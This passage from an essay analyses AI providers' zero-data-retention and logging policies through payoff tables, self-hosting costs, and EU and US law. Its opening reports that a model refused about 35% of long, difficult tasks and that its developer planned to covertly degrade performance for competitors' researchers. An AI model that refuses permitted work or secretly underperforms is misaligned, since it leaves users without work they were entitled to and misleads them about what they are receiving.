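Customers had other reasons to avoid Fable. VKTR reported that Anthropic redirected many biology and chemistry requests from Fable to Opus 4.8. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered such a switch, but evaluators found that Fable refused about 35% of a set of long, difficult tasks. Anthropic had also planned to secretly reduce Fable's performance for people training competing models. It apologised and promised to make such measures visible, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic admits wrong tradeoff after invisibly throttling rival AI researchers*.

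Anthropic could lose a Fable sale and still keep the customer, because Microsoft's programmers or a hospital could switch to another Claude model. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison cites. The retention rule may have slowed that growth but didn't stop it.

Later sales won't settle the matter either, because Anthropic made several changes at once in September and it would be hard to tell which one caused any rise in Fable's sales. It cut the cost of typical Fable workloads by an estimated 25%, reduced unnecessary blocking and offered ZDR. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes ZDR and price together as the big win for customers.

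Anthropic could estimate the effect of restoring ZDR by comparing customers that regained it with customers that never had it. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable's share of spending rose from 2% to 10% in the first group and from 8% to 12% in the second. Both groups got the price cut, so it could explain roughly four points of the first group's eight-point increase, and ZDR would probably explain the other four. The groups might differ in other ways, but this comparison would still be much better evidence than Ramp's single percentage.

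Some of the best evidence that the retention rule had drawbacks comes from the companies quoted in Anthropic's September announcement. One said that holding the data itself let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it couldn't before. None defended the original rule. Wells Fargo, Stripe and the data-storage company Snowflake all supported monitoring with logs that the customer controlled. Omar Santos, an engineer at the network company Cisco, told Help Net Security much the same thing when the beta opened.

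### A game with two providers

A provider that believes in retention might still not want to require it alone. Suppose providers A and B sell equally good models, and each must either require logs on its own servers or offer ZDR. The example below uses invented figures for annual profit, in millions of dollars, relative to the case where both offer ZDR.

- A provider that requires logs avoids $8 million in losses from misuse, such as fraud, investigations and damage to its reputation.
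- If only one provider requires logs, it loses customers worth $20 million. Those worth $15 million go to the rival, and the rest switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
- If both require logs, most of these customers stay because neither provider offers ZDR. Each provider still loses $5 million to open-weight models.

| | B requires logs | B offers ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires logs** | A +3, B +3 | A −12, B +15 |
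| **A offers ZDR** | A +15, B −12 | A 0, B 0 |

If B requires logs, A makes $15 million by offering ZDR and $3 million by requiring logs. If B offers ZDR, A makes nothing extra by also offering it and loses $12 million by requiring logs. A is therefore $12 million better off offering ZDR whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both offer ZDR and make nothing extra, although each would have made $3 million if both had required logs.

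The same reasoning works with other numbers. Let *s* be the misuse losses that a provider avoids by keeping logs, *g* the profit it loses to its rival when it requires them alone, and *k* the profit it loses to open-weight models. Then:

- requiring logs pays for one provider if *s* > *g* + *k*
- requiring logs together pays for both if *s* > *k*

If *g* is 15 and *k* is 5, the dilemma exists when *s* is between 5 and 20. Above 20, each provider would require logs without encouragement.

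Unlike provider A, Anthropic could keep customers by selling them older models under ZDR. If A could do the same, and customers worth $12 million of the $20 million stayed and remained equally profitable, A would lose $8 million by acting alone. Its lower misuse losses would exactly offset that. This may help explain why Anthropic was willing to go first. The advantage would shrink as Anthropic's older models fell further behind OpenAI's best ZDR model.

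Criminals can switch providers too. Zhipu's staff moved to an older Claude model and a competitor's model when Fable's safeguards got in their way. If A's rule drove so much misuse to B that it cost B more than $12 million, B would do better to require logs too. Each provider would then want to match the other, so they could get stuck with either policy because neither would gain by changing it alone.

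### A cheaper way to monitor

Now suppose A and B can use customer-held logging instead. It avoids only $6 million in misuse losses, because a dishonest customer can interfere with the log, and it costs the provider $1 million to run. A provider that uses it alone loses customers worth $2 million, half to the rival and half to open-weight models. If both use it, each loses only the customers worth $1 million who move to open-weight models.

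| | B uses customer-held logs | B offers plain ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses customer-held logs** | A +4, B +4 | A +3, B +1 |
| **A offers plain ZDR** | A +1, B +3 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B are now each $3 million better off with monitoring, whatever the other does. The weaker safeguard survives competition because it drives away far fewer customers.

This is roughly what happened in 2026. Anthropic moved from logs it could hold to logs its customers hold. OpenAI started from plain ZDR and moved the other way by building Private Safety Processing, which it now generally requires for projects that use GPT-6 Cyber under ZDR. But payoffs are easy to fit to events that have already happened, so the match only weakly supports the model.

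The argument for cooperation also depends on retention preventing a fair amount of misuse. If provider-held logs avoided losses of only $1 million, each provider would lose $4 million when both required them. They would be right to offer ZDR, and competition would spare customers a burden that achieved little. Requiring customer-held logs would also lose the providers money if the benefit of those logs fell by the same proportion.

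In simulated tests of distributed cyberattacks, keeping a history reduced missed campaigns by between a quarter and a half. If losses fell at the same rate, a provider without logs would need to be losing roughly $16 million to $32 million a year from missed campaigns for logging to save it $8 million. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures for these losses, so outsiders can't tell whether the two companies actually face a dilemma.

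Providers also don't bear most of the damage from misuse. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer far more than the company that sold the model. Suppose logs save a provider $1 million a year and save other people $30 million. Both providers would still choose ZDR, even though the public has good reason to want the logs. This is an argument for regulation even when the providers face no dilemma between themselves.

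### When customers can run the model themselves

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need a provider to promise zero data retention, because no provider receives its prompts. The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but they may be good enough for tasks such as summarising a hospital discharge letter.

Self-hosting would be expensive for the hospital compared with buying from Anthropic. At Fable 5.1's prices, processing 500 letters a day, each with 1,900 input and 240 output tokens, would cost $15.50 a day. If a server with eight graphics processors rented for $2 per processor per hour, running it continuously would cost $384 a day, excluding staff to maintain it. A smaller model would need less hardware, but the hospital would still be unlikely to save money.

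The software company with 1,000 programmers could more believably threaten to leave. Its agents send 50 billion tokens a day. Even if every token qualified for Fable 5.1's lowest price, $0.25 per million for rereading cached text, the bill would be $12,500 a day before any output. That would rent about 32 of those servers. Whether 32 would be enough depends on the model the company would run on them, but it could at least consider leaving.

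Cheaper or better open-weight models would make any retention rule harder to sustain. If the loss to open-weight models in the first table rose from $5 million to $10 million, requiring logs together would leave both providers $2 million worse off. They would then have no reason to cooperate, even if each could trust the other.

A customer who leaves for a self-hosted open-weight model also escapes the provider's other safeguards, because no outside company can run a classifier on each request or suspend the account. This matters little if the customer is an honest hospital. A criminal group could have used the open-weight model anyway, so a logging rule protects mainly against misuse that requires a more capable model. The rule's value therefore depends on how far closed models are ahead of open-weight ones, and how long they stay ahead.

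Customers without their own hardware can rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. This may restore some of the provider's checks, but not necessarily the logging. AWS, for example, exempts four of OpenAI's openly released models from the storage it applies to OpenAI's other models.

### What the law requires

A law could change providers' incentives by penalising those that refuse to keep logs. In the first game, each provider gains $12 million by choosing ZDR, so an expected penalty above that amount would make logging the better choice. If regulators caught half the violations, the fine would have to exceed $24 million. No law in force in December 2026 works this way.

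The European Union's AI Act comes closest, but it doesn't require providers to verify business customers or store their prompts. Since August 2025 it has placed extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

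A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, explains how providers can comply with the EU AI Act. Its examples of safety measures include monitoring inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users. A provider could cite a default rule like Anthropic's or customer checks like OpenAI's as part of its compliance, but could also argue that per-request classifiers are enough. The Act's separate logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than to all traffic through a provider's API.

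Europe also requires AI companies to mark generated text. Anthropic signed a second code on this in July 2026 and now adds an invisible watermark to text from its newer models. According to Anthropic, the watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation. It could help show that Claude probably wrote a phishing email, but not which customer asked for it.

Neither California's frontier AI law, SB 53, nor New York's RAISE Act requires KYC checks or a log of customers' requests. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The RAISE Act has similar aims, but its main duties don't begin until 1 January 2027.

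Incident reporting could reward a provider for keeping fewer records. A company can report only the incidents it knows about, and it will know about fewer if it keeps no records. Regulators comparing two providers' reports might wrongly conclude that the one with less monitoring had safer customers.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule, not yet final, that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who rent computing infrastructure and to report some large training projects. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the rule targets people who rent computers, and it wouldn't create a record of anyone's prompts even if finalized.

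The table also includes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Like other voluntary agreements between AI companies and governments, they mostly concern how companies test and control their own models.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Requires customer checks? | Requires logs of business prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | In force | No, but the code lists vetting as an option | No, but the code lists monitoring as an option |
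| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Main duties start in January 2027 | No | No |
| US rule for cloud companies | Proposed | Yes, for foreign customers renting infrastructure | No |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | No | No |

Two older kinds of law affect providers more directly. American companies can face penalties for serving people under sanctions, even by mistake, so they have a strong reason to screen customers' names. They must also report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find and preserve what they report. Both kinds of law apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither can attract customers by promising to ignore them. A logging law could have the same effect on these two companies, but it would not cover self-hosted models or providers outside its jurisdiction.

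### What the providers may agree among themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI can't safely solve the problem by agreeing to stop offering ZDR, because American and European competition laws restrict agreements between rivals, including those about quality as well as price. To a bank, ZDR is part of the product's quality. If the two companies agreed to withdraw it, the bank would lose a choice it now uses to make them compete.

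AI companies that agree to require retention might violate antitrust law even if their goal is safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price, supposedly because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies could argue that a narrow rule about safety logs is different from a ban on price competition, but they would be taking a legal risk.

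The European Commission has also punished an agreement about a technical feature. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on emissions cleaning beyond what the law required. That agreement held back an improvement, whereas a shared logging rule would be meant to make products safer. But customers who value confidentiality could say that an agreement to end ZDR would hold back an improvement too.

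The companies have safer ways to coordinate. They can share information about attackers, as long as they don't use the exchange to settle prices or customer terms. They can help an independent body write an open standard for detecting misuse across requests, and each provider can choose whether to adopt it. American law also gives companies broad freedom to lobby together for legislation, even if it would reduce competition between them. If Congress then required logs, the providers would be keeping them to comply with the law rather than with a private agreement.

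A cloud company can set a common logging rule for the models it offers from different developers without negotiating with rival clouds. AWS and Google Cloud already log at least some traffic to OpenAI's advanced models by default. A customer that switches from Anthropic to OpenAI through either cloud may therefore still have to accept some logging or ask for an exemption.

Large customers could also push providers towards a shared standard. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, an organisation of large American financial and energy companies, worked with Anthropic on who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. If each bank wrote similar terms into its contracts with OpenAI, both providers would have to build similar systems. The banks would need legal advice before agreeing on joint terms, because competition law also covers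 buyers. Because they would write the terms to protect themselves, they would have more reason to insist on alerts about stolen keys than on a way to catch a bank that lies.
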